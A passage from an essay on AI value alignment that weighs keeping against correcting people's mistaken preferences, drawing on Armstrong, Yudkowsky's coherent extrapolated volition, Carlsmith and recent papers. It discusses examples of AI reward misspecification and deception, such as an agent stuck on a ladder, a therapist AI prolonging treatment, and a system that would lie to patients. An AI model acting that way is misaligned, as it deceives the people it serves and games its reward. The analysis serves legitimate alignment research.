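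He accepts that a few biases are expensive today, including fear of flying and the public's obsession with terrorism, but he blames part of the expense on inefficient governments. An AI that aimed to keep people alive while respecting their fear of terrorism could put on the most spectacular security displays for the money. It would favour preventing terrorist deaths over other deaths only as much as it had to. It might even defuse the gut reaction that gives attacks much of their impact.

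Armstrong also expects that satisfying biases will sacrifice relatively less value as AI systems grow more powerful, because a powerful system has more plans to choose from. A small calculation supports this. Suppose the values of $n$ possible plans are random numbers between 0 and 1, so that the best plan is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, and a quirk rules out half of the plans at random. The quirk lowers the average value of the best plan from about 0.91 to 0.83 with 10 plans, but only from 0.999 to 0.998 with 1,000. This holds only if the quirk is unrelated to how good a plan is. A quirk that ruled out the better half would lower the best plan's value by about half at any level of power.

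Since the house owner refuses to sell, her assistant could instead borrow against the house to pay for a stairlift and a gardener. If her attachment to the house is a bias, keeping that bias would then cost her some interest on the loan, but she could still use much of her wealth.

One commenter on the essay found the bread example worrying, because a system that can work around biases can work around real preferences too. Armstrong replied that the system would also be satisfying the preferences it works around. That is reasonable if the system knows exactly what would satisfy them. But an assistant keeps a doubtful preference because it may be a value, and if it does the minimum to satisfy that preference, it does only the minimum for a real value too. Selling the house to an investor who lets the owner stay as a tenant would satisfy an attachment to living there, but not an attachment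 to owning a house. Similarly, the bakers who shrink their loaves obey the price cap but defeat its purpose. So reducing what a system must give up to keep a preference may also reduce how well the preference is protected. Defusing people's reaction to terrorism goes further, because it changes the preference itself.

A second objection in the comments describes someone who wants something sweet but mistakenly believes cucumbers are sweet. If they ask for a cucumber, they will get one. Armstrong replied that a bias is more like wanting something sweet except between 2 and 3 pm, so a shop could stock only sweet things and keep the customer out for that hour. The bread analogy covers mistakes like the one in Armstrong's example, which limits what the shop may do for an hour, but not the one in the commenter's, which determines what the shop provides.

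### What incoherent choices cost people

The classic argument that people lose a lot through inconsistent preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and could go on paying forever. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for cases of this and found 107 articles, but none showed a person being continually exploited in this way.

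They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Suppose someone would choose lottery ticket A over ticket B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell them B for $5, offer to swap it for A, which they prefer, and then buy A back for $3. They would end up $2 poorer with no ticket. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. Participants in these experiments mostly learned quickly to avoid reversals. In one experiment, the rate of reversals began at 33 percent, halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5 percent after nine.

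Arkes and colleagues found even less evidence of harm from other kinds of incoherence. None of 200 publications on people whose choice between two options changes when a third appears showed that this left them worse off. On choices that depend on whether the wording mentions gains or losses, they found only some negotiation studies, in which the number of deals could affect students' grades. They then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples they had missed. The researchers suggested ten studies, one of which deserved a closer look. In one experiment with more than 800 people, those whose preferences were inconsistent over time even earned more on average.

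Arkes and colleagues warn that the lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Few researchers had looked for them, perhaps because the costs seemed obvious, and those who looked and found nothing may have had trouble publishing. Still, the lack of evidence supports Armstrong better than the bread analogy does, at least for quirks that are inconsistencies.

A mistake can be consistent, though. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 percent sure that it does. Those probabilities are consistent because they add up to 100 percent. A similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

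Participants in the experiments stopped making the reversals after losing money a few times. Armstrong's single utility function would be immune to money pumps, but it would have to replace the two prices for ticket B, one implied by the person's choice and one the person states, with a single number. If the higher price is a mistake and the system adopts it, the system will keep overpaying for such tickets until somebody corrects it.

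### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a more serious version of the cucumber example, in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she chose them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that confuses the two attributes to her a value she doesn't hold, which is a form of retention error.

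Marklund and colleagues show that a system that rewards sensible steps towards a goal can still produce the worst possible behaviour. Their three-state example is abstract, but imagining a traveller makes it easier to follow.

| State | Traveller's version | True reward per day | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | At home | 0 | Each day, a small chance $\epsilon$ of reaching the airport, if the system tries |
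| Instrumental goal | At the airport | −1 | The system either moves on to the holiday or stays |
| Terminal goal | On holiday | $M$ | Back home the next day |

Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 1 percent. The best policy is always to move on. A full cycle then takes 102 days on average, 100 of them at home, and earns $100 - 1 = 99$ points, or about 0.97 a day. In general the best average is

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

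Now suppose the system gives a day at the airport a reward of 1 instead of −1 because the traveller is keen to get to airports. Under this scoring, the full cycle earns 101 points in 102 days, or about 0.99 a day, while staying at the airport earns 1 a day. So the system takes the traveller to the airport and keeps them there. The true average reward is then −1 a day, the lowest any policy can produce.

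Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of error as a mixture. Let $r$ be the true reward of a state and $V$ the total reward that somebody there can look forward to, compared with the long-run average. (Researchers call $V$ the state's "value", in a different sense of the word from the one used for what people care about.) The learned reward, after any rescaling, is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

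where $\beta$ measures how far the system confuses the two. With the numbers above, and counting home as zero, $V$ is about 97 at the airport and 99 on holiday, because someone at the airport is almost on holiday. This is why a little confusion does so much damage. A $\beta$ of just over 2 percent is enough to keep the traveller at the airport forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion, however small, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach.

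Standard reward learning makes exactly this mistake. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the system assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip and choose between the totals, with some random error. But people also care about where a clip ends. A clip that ends at a departure gate looks better than one that ends on the sofa, even though nobody enjoys the gate. In a more realistic model, the probability of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is

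$$\sigma\Big(\big[R(h) + V(\text{end of } h)\big] - \big[R(h') + V(\text{end of } h')\big]\Big)$$

where $R$ is the total reward within a clip and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. A system that leaves out the $V$ terms has to explain people's choices by rewards alone, so it attributes the appeal of what comes next to the state itself. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, unlimited data leads the system to learn $V$ in place of $r$. The confusion is then total. Longer clips produce a mixture.

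According to Marklund and colleagues, two features make an environment sensitive to this error. States with high reward, like the holiday, must be hard to visit often. There must also be states, like the airport, that the system can visit often and that lead to high reward, but whose own reward is well below average.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. The player has to get past a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns it is good to get a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute. It might repeat that exercise indefinitely and never build up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and it would receive no more reward. They acknowledge that a company would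 probably notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of $r$ and $V$.

The house owner's refusals could mislead an assistant in the same way. If she turned down £400,000 because she expected a better offer, an assistant that thought she liked turning offers down would also refuse £700,000, and might seek out more offers just to refuse them. Armstrong's bread regulation is different because the bakers want to satisfy it and get on with their business, while a system that treats refusing as a reward has no other goal to pursue.

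### Preferences that harm other people

Some preferences are expensive because other people pay for them. Suppose a newcomer arrives in a town of 1,000 people who would each slightly prefer him to be worse off. Give his interest in his own life a weight of 1, and each resident's hostility a weight of 0.002. The hostility adds up to 2, so an AI system that sums everyone's preferences gives his welfare a total weight of

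$$1 - 1{,}000 \times 0.002 = -1$$

The system would then make him as badly off as it could, though no resident feels more than a faint dislike.

A system can work around some hostile preferences. If the residents don't want to meet the newcomer, it can find him a house on the far side of town. But if they want him to suffer, the only way to satisfy them without doing much harm is to make them believe that he is suffering. Armstrong's security example might permit this kind of pretence. Anyone who allows a system to fake the satisfaction of cruel wishes needs a good explanation of why it shouldn't do the same with kind ones.

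History suggests that mistaken preferences are common. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and similar wrongs. They argue that these practices came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, and that often even the victims didn't find the practices obviously wrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, conclude from humanity's moral record that AI systems built to follow people's preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as avert one.

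On some moral views, retaining even a tiny amount of cruelty would make the future much worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which good and bad things count separately, each with diminishing returns. A civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could be close to the most value that good things can add, so more of them would make little difference, while the first bad things would still count at nearly full strength. On a natural version of this view, using one part in $10^{22}$ of all resources for bad things would keep the future below half its potential.

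### Preferences that are never satisfied

A harmless preference can also divert resources from better uses if no amount satisfies it. Suppose a system divides resources between one real good, whose value is the square root of the resources it receives, and one mistaken preference, which the system values at only 0.01 per unit. The system funds the real good up to 2,500 units, beyond which another unit would add less than 0.01, and gives everything else to the mistaken preference.

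| Total resources | Share that goes to the mistake | Loss of real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.75% | 95% |

The loss from the mistake grows as the system becomes more powerful, which is the opposite of what Armstrong expected. The mistaken preference's low weight only delays the problem. If the mistaken preference had diminishing returns of the same kind as the real good, the system would give it about 0.01 percent of the resources at every scale, and the loss would be about 0.005 percent.

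Rivalry and moral convictions can both produce preferences that no amount of resources will fully satisfy. If two neighbours each want a taller tower than the other, more stone will not satisfy both. On the moral views that Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation puts to the best use. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

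A system that keeps a mistaken linear view may devote nearly all available resources to it, while a system that drops a correct one loses nearly all the value, so a general rule in favour of keeping preferences is of little use here. The loss from keeping a mistaken preference also depends on what people's real values are like. If a small share of the available resources is enough to get people almost everything they really care about, the remaining galaxies can go to a mistaken preference with almost no loss.

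### Moral errors that become permanent

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Most people would consider this world a triumph, but it could contain a serious moral error that troubled nobody in power, such as treating conscious digital minds as property. One possible catastrophe they list is that the first generation able to lock in its values might do so without reflecting on them.

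Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, raised a similar objection to Armstrong's procedure for combining preferences. If there are objective moral truths, a system built on people's present preferences might leave those truths in control of only a small fraction of the universe, which Dai considered a terrible outcome. Relying on meta-preferences didn't reassure him, because many people seem to have terrible ones. He thought that schemes like Armstrong's would be unnecessary without a race to build powerful AI, and that it would be better to understand first how philosophy makes progress, a subject known as metaphilosophy. Whether people must solve it before they can trust AI systems with questions about the long-run future is also a topic of his later interview in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*

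Armstrong replied that he would defer to a particular moral theory if given compelling reasons, but that the idea of objective moral truth seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on it. If someone's meta-preferences were terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He also acknowledged that his procedure aims for stability. He expects people's values to settle once they can modify themselves, and he concedes that this will be hard on anyone who prizes continual moral growth.

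Dai's worry doesn't really depend on objective moral truth. MacAskill points out in *Better Futures* (2025) that someone who rejects it can still fear a future that conflicts with the values they would have after careful reflection. MacAskill thinks people should assume that they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. Even if good futures are rare, people may still reach one by aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to aircraft, which are common although very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies. Engineers learned to build aircraft by correcting their designs, and lock-in would prevent people from correcting their values in the same way.

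Lock-in might also happen without anyone deciding on it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and influence them in return. At each step, a person's values move towards those that suit current conditions, with strength $w$, and towards the assistant's picture of the person, with strength $\alpha$. The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$ and everyone faces the same ones, the equations imply that people's values settle at a distance of

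$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

behind the values that suit those conditions. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the lag is five times what it would be without the assistant. If the assistant learns much faster, with $\lambda = 0.8$, the lag is only 1.25 times as long. People might not notice the problem, because in this model they trust an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

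Their model measures success by how well values fit the surrounding society, and they acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes a moral duty. But the model suggests that keeping a person's preferences is much less dangerous if the system updates them quickly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that current methods of updating replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", since the system still treats the latest version as something to optimise. Updating also helps only if the later preferences are better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI system should follow the earlier or the later preference when someone's moral judgment changes. A system that always follows the later one treats every change as an improvement.

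Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how a whole population might get stuck. In their model, $N-1$ people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people take measurements, the system learns from what they believe, and they learn from the system. Nobody allows for the fact that the system's opinion already contains their own, so they count the same evidence again and again. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the system gives to each person's opinion, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the system's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group ends up with a confident false belief whenever

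$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Below the threshold, everybody eventually finds the truth.

They looked for signs of this in a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, excluding 97,809 that looked mostly automated. By their main measure, the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages lost diversity faster after each of three model updates. But over the whole year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Six further tests on the most active users all pointed towards a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and don't know why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot is an indirect measure of what they value. The formal model also concerns beliefs that have a correct answer, which values may not.

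In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary training on human feedback would pass on today's moral blind spots, and they propose teaching AI systems how morals have changed in the past. They trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries, beginning with the 13th, to stand in for the people of the time. They tested whether an AI system could keep up with changing values, anticipate later ones, and avoid holding the simulated people back. Methods that extrapolated from past changes did not consistently beat methods that only followed the values of each century. The researchers call these results exploratory, and their models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Their scoring counts values as more advanced the closer they are to those of later centuries, which is a large assumption about history.

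Moral error is a problem for Armstrong's policy, but correcting preferences would not necessarily solve it. Many slave owners in 1700 had no doubts about slavery, so a rule about doubtful preferences would not have applied to their preference for it. A designer who wanted to correct people's mistakes would have identified them by the moral standards of 1700. The danger comes from making anyone's values permanent, including the designer's, though a policy of keeping preferences does preserve errors that people had already begun to question.

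### Fragility counts against keeping too

A more direct objection to Armstrong uses his own premise. Human values with one bias added are slightly different from the right values. If values are fragile in Carlsmith's broad sense, optimising hard for slightly different values leads to a poor outcome, so keeping the bias should too. Fragility would then be a reason to fear both errors, and premise 2 would undermine premise 3.

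Armstrong therefore needs a narrower kind of fragility, in which leaving out a value is disastrous but adding one is not. This holds when every real good is necessary and the added value only uses up some resources, as with the geometric mean. But Cross and colleagues' railway agent left nothing out, and its only error was giving the crash a high score. Keeping a mistaken preference can therefore be as catastrophic as deleting a real one.

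If a system mistakenly includes a preference that always adds between 0 and $m$ points, but has everything else right, it loses at most $m$ points of value by acting on that preference. This is true even if fully satisfying the preference would mean destroying something essential, because the system would not give up more than $m$ points for it. The objection therefore fails if $m$ is small compared with what is at stake.

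The size of an error must be compared with what the system can actually achieve. In the traveller's case, the system overrated the airport by 2 points a day. The holiday was worth 100, but the best possible policy earned only 0.97 a day, so the error was large enough to ruin the outcome. The mistaken preference that took 99.75 percent of the resources had a tiny weight, but there was no limit on how many points it could collect. Each resident disliked the newcomer only slightly, but together their dislike added up to a large amount.

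A designer could cap the weight of every doubtful preference, but this would bring back the risk of deletion. If the preference is a real value that deserves more weight than the cap allows, the system will sacrifice it once other values outweigh it. For a value that everything else depends on, such as boredom in Yudkowsky's example, that could be as bad as leaving it out.

If the house owner's attachment is only a bias, it adds at most £393,000 to her price, and an offer of £800,000 would overcome it. The fear of terrorism may have no such limit. A public that wanted the chance of another attack to be exactly zero would always have a reason to demand more security, however cheaply an AI could provide it.

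## The case for correcting preferences

If preserving mistaken preferences can do this much harm, perhaps a system should correct them. It would then need a standard for what counts as correct, and many philosophers and economists have proposed what the person would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. An assistant that overrules a mistaken preference on this basis can say it is doing what the person would have asked for.

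### What a better-informed person would want

Philosophers call theories of this kind full-information accounts of what is good for a person. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant facts. A nervous flyer who did this with accident statistics might lose the fear of flying, and by Brandt's test that fear would be irrational.

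Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, rather than what the informed version would want for itself. The two can differ because an informed person no longer needs some things that an uninformed person needs. For example, someone who already knows who the murderer is has less reason to read the detective story. Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

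The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true ones. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, when adding up preferences to determine what is good for society. In the town where 1,000 people each slightly want a newcomer to suffer, excluding those preferences would raise the weight of his welfare from −1 to 1.

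Correcting for ignorance might not remove the residents' hostility, because they could know everything about the newcomer and still dislike him. Harsanyi excludes their hostility for a separate, moral reason. He thinks that people's preferences matter to us because of our sympathy for them, and sympathy cannot require anyone to help with cruelty.

A full-information account would partly help the house owner's assistant. If the owner refuses £400,000 only because she overestimates how long she would miss the house, an informed version of her would probably sell. But information may not remove the endowment effect. Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner still chose whichever food was nearest the front. Similarly, a fully informed owner might still want £700,000 for her house simply because it is hers, and the assistant would then have no grounds for correcting her.

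### Why should the actual person listen?

Full-information accounts start from the hard-to-dispute claim that satisfying a misinformed preference may leave someone no better off. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, grants this but argues that the accounts are unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the informed self would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing about the others. A person who has tried city life, for example, can no longer experience a sheltered village as somebody who has never left it does. The informed self could be made to forget each life before trying the next, but it would then have to remember them all together to choose, and the memories might affect one another.

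David Velleman raised the related objection to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in many ways. A patient may dread an operation after watching a film of it but want it after studying a graph of survival rates. Both representations can be vivid and accurate, so the instruction to consider the facts vividly doesn't determine which one to use or what the patient would want.

Connie Rosati objects that what a person can appreciate depends partly on their character, so someone who could fully appreciate every possible life would need a very different character from the one they started with. The result might be a wise and well-meaning stranger, and she questions whether that stranger's wishes have the authority to decide what is good for the original person.

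*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes the appeal of desire-based theories to the intuition that the standard for judging someone's life should not be "completely alien to the agent’s own ends and goals". The more a theory idealizes the person whose desires it counts, the more it risks bringing back an alien standard.

This objection is weak against small corrections. Lonnie would thank anyone who told him about the milk, and he could understand it without becoming a different person. The objection is much stronger if the owner's assistant sells her house because a version of her with perfect knowledge of every possible life would not have minded.

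### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written five years before *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for correcting preferences. The paper starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and argues that giving Fred box A because he asked for it would not really help him.

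Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky defines an extrapolation's "distance" as roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would agree about box B at once, so that distance is short. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

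Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should first work out the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole. He sets out the conditions for this in a sentence with eight parts. He did not intend such a system to manage every detail of people's lives, but the example of the house owner can still illustrate the conditions.

| Condition | What the system works out | Applied to the house owner |
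|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | What people would want with the facts | Would she refuse if she knew how similar sellers felt a year later? |
| "Thought faster" | What they would want after more and better thinking | Would she find a way to raise money without selling? |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What they would want with the character they aspire to | Does she wish she were less sentimental? |
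| "Had grown up farther together" | What they would want after more life among other people | What would she think after years of talking to friends who had moved? |
| Wishes converge | Whether the extrapolation gives a predictable answer | If she might go either way, the system waits for her decision |
| Wishes cohere | How far different people's wishes agree, allowing for their strength | This matters more for rules that affect everyone |
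| Extrapolated as people wish | Which desires they would want it to count | Would she want her sentimentality to count? |
| Interpreted as people wish | Whether they would want a different procedure | Would she rather that nobody extrapolated her wishes? |

The third condition goes beyond correcting factual beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, then invents the justification that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. A system that kept every preference it had doubts about might have kept Fred's wish to kill Steve.

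Yudkowsky also wanted the procedure to allow for moral growth. He suspected that one of today's ordinary practices would horrify people in the future as slavery horrifies people now, and that nobody could be sure which one. A system that extrapolates people's moral development could discover the mistake even if its programmers had not recognised it. This would address the problem of the designer in 1700 who tries to correct slave owners by the moral standards of the time.

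### How the procedure tries to protect fragile values

In the same essay, Yudkowsky gives an early version of the argument about fragility. Picture human motivation as a sum of hundreds of drives:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

He says that people don't really have utility functions and that the number is only for illustration. If programmers wrote down ten great moral principles that somehow captured the first ten drives, the AI would still disregard the other 235, which is a huge deletion error. It might, for example, keep people from harm "at the cost of our liberty".

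Coherent extrapolated volition starts from a model of whole human minds instead of such a list, so it can take account of drives that no programmer thought of. If it works, a value disappears only when the people who hold it would give it up on reflection. In principle, it could remove Fred's wish to kill Steve and leave Fred's dislike of boredom alone.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the system should be quicker to accept a "no" than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young system should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. This is close to Armstrong's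 caution about losing values, although Yudkowsky wanted to correct preferences much more extensively.

Within two days of writing this, however, Yudkowsky worried that the rules favouring "no" would make it too hard for humanity to replace his first procedure with a better one. He no longer assumed that the first procedure should include them. His doubt was reasonable, because a rule that makes values hard to delete also makes it hard to correct errors in the procedure.

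Yudkowsky also considered letting someone check the result of extrapolating human preferences. A "Last Judge" would look at the future that the system planned and answer only yes or no. But Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even many who hated slavery would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A veto based on their horror would have blocked moral progress. But if the judge must ignore horror, it is not clear what would count as evidence that the extrapolation had gone wrong.

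Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people doing this to one another. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the helper should accept that. In his view, people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to interfere in others' lives in order to help them. By this standard, an assistant no wiser than a human adviser could explain the endowment effect to the house owner but would have to accept her answer.

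The full procedure was not meant for such an assistant. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation, describes it as something to try with an extremely advanced AI if its makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. The procedure is therefore a proposal about where correction might end, and it gives little guidance on what a system should do while it still understands people poorly.

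### The same person, a different answer

Carlsmith defines value fragility in terms of what agents would value after reflection, but he has also written about the limits of idealised values. In one thought experiment, a series of improvements gives him a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something no human can understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The actual Joe, who could make a world of happy puppies instead, has to decide whether his improved self has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

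One might answer that it depends on whether the improvements were good ones. Carlsmith considers three ways to tell, and finds problems with each.

One approach is to choose a procedure that is best for everyone, such as giving people full information. But facts alone do not resolve every conflict between the things someone cares about, and the order in which a person learns the facts may also matter. Suppose a novel contains no false claims but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Giving people full information would seem to require having them read it. The new egoist would say the novel had improved their understanding, while an altruist who heard about it beforehand might call it brainwashing.

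A second way is to let people choose the procedure themselves, as Yudkowsky partly does when he asks who they wish they were. But people may be as undecided about that as about anything else. This approach also gives meta-preferences priority over other preferences, which needs justification. If the house owner loves her home but wishes she were less sentimental, it isn't clear why that wish should override her love of the home, especially since she may have recently picked up the wish from a self-help book.

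Finally, one could use the idealisation procedure that people would choose after being idealised. This is circular, and even a bad procedure could easily win the approval of the people it changed. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

A simple model shows how much luck could matter. Suppose that the owner begins with one reason to stay and one reason to sell, and then thinks of new reasons one at a time. Reasons that fit her current view come to mind more easily, so if a fraction $x$ of her reasons so far favour staying, the next one favours staying with probability $x$. This process is called a Pólya urn. As she goes on thinking, $x$ always approaches a limit, but that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two versions of her could therefore follow the same procedure for as long as they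 liked, and one could end up sure that she should stay while the other was just as sure that she should sell.

If she begins with ten reasons on each side, $x$ settles between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95 percent of cases. Preferences that start with many reasons are therefore more stable in this model. More reflection makes each version of her more settled without bringing the different versions closer together. Real reflection may work better, because people can notice that they are looking for reasons on only one side, but a procedure has to include that safeguard.

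Yudkowsky recognized the risk that different satisfactory starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He wasn't very worried, provided that all of them led to what he called a "Nice Place to Live". His position is reasonable if every endpoint keeps the things that make life worth living. It is harder to reconcile with Carlsmith's broad version of value fragility, under which even small differences between the endpoints are dangerous.

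Idealisation may still be useful when the changes are small. One suggestion in reply to Carlsmith, which he considers reasonable, is to proceed in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. He also expects most plausible idealised versions of a person to agree about some things, such as not devoting their lives to eating bricks. But many small steps can add up to a large change, and a person who would approve of each step might not approve of the overall result. Carlsmith concludes that a hypothetical self has no authority over what people should value unless they choose to give it that authority.

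### A floor under people's preferences

A simpler proposal is to correct preferences only in some areas and to state those areas openly. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should train systems to meet a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer, and to adapt to people's differing values above that floor.

Advocates of correcting preferences argue that even coherent, widely shared preferences can keep societies in a bad state. For example, where officials expect bribes, helping people get by may mean helping them pay. An AI that learned from local behaviour could make corruption more efficient. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. They also cite a European survey in which 68 percent agreed that bribery and connections are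 often the easiest way to get some public services.

The European figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who thinks bribery works may still hate it. Kazeev and Phan themselves describe tolerance of corruption as a rational adaptation to bad institutions. Such tolerance is therefore a stronger reason to distrust what people do in a bad situation than to distrust what they care about. A full-information account might give the same verdict if it were used to determine which institutions people would choose.

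Each part of the floor has a standard other than popularity. A claim is accurate if it fits the facts. Competence depends on results, such as whether a treatment works. Honesty requires a system's statements to match its own estimates, and lawfulness means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, including the state. Kazeev and Phan accept that choosing these standards reflects a particular tradition, but they argue that one can check whether each standard is met without asking what most people like.

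Competence is the objective, which the system tries to achieve as well as it can. The other three parts are constraints on how it may do so. If no action satisfies all the constraints, the system can refuse.

Honesty has to be a constraint because lies sometimes produce good results. Suppose that a treatment works for 60 percent of the patients who complete it, and that half of them complete it when they hear the true figure. If the system tells them 90 percent, four-fifths complete it. The share of patients who recover is

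$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\% \quad \text{with the truth, and} \quad 0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\% \quad \text{with the lie.}$$

If developers judged a system only by how many patients recover, it would learn to lie. They could penalize lying, but the penalty would have to outweigh a gain of 18 percentage points in the recovery rate here, and it would have to be ten times as large for a disease with ten times as much at stake. A constraint rules out lying, however useful the lie would be. Kazeev and Phan compare this kind of deception to flattery. A system that seeks approval tells people what they want to hear, and one that seeks good outcomes may tell them whatever makes them behave well.

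This is also Kazeev and Phan's main disagreement with Yudkowsky. If an extrapolated humanity approved of kind lies, a system that followed humanity's volition would tell them, but Kazeev and Phan would forbid them. They add that accuracy and competence are already part of what Yudkowsky means by knowing more and thinking faster, and that developers can test for both today.

In practice, their honesty rule allows some exceptions. They accept that users will abandon an assistant that lectures them for wanting a sales pitch, so they let assistants write persuasive copy but not invent customer testimonials. They also accept that companies will comply with laws that require them to omit information.

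The floor has a more serious gap. Kazeev and Phan discuss hitting children as an example of a common preference that AI systems should not reflect. About 30 percent of adults worldwide think that physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and it remains legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, where the lawfulness requirement does not rule it out. Accuracy and competence rule it out if the goal is a healthy child, because the evidence of harm is strong. But Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's goal and treat disputes over goals as legitimate differences of value, so their approach might not correct a parent who wants obedience above all. They say that separate safety limits on harmful requests would remain, and protecting children in such cases would depend largely on those limits.

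The floor requires no correction for most preferences that Armstrong wanted to protect. No outside standard determines what a house should be worth to its owner, so her attachment is one of the differences that Kazeev and Phan would leave alone. Her assistant should tell her what similar houses sell for and how risky her stairs are. It must not exaggerate the risk to persuade her to move to a flat, even if she would be happier there.

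### Correcting what evolution put there

Dale and Saad consider a more radical reason to revise values, which is that natural selection produced many of them. They compare this to learning that a pill caused your belief about where baobab trees come from. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. According to these arguments, natural selection favoured whatever values helped people's ancestors reproduce, and there is no reason to expect those values to match moral truth.

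Some of these arguments apply only to particular values. Philosophers have used them against the desire for retribution and the view that humans matter more than other animals. Others apply to every moral belief. Dale and Saad point out that the most ambitious arguments leave no basis for correcting people's values, because choosing a better standard would depend on judgments that evolution also shaped.

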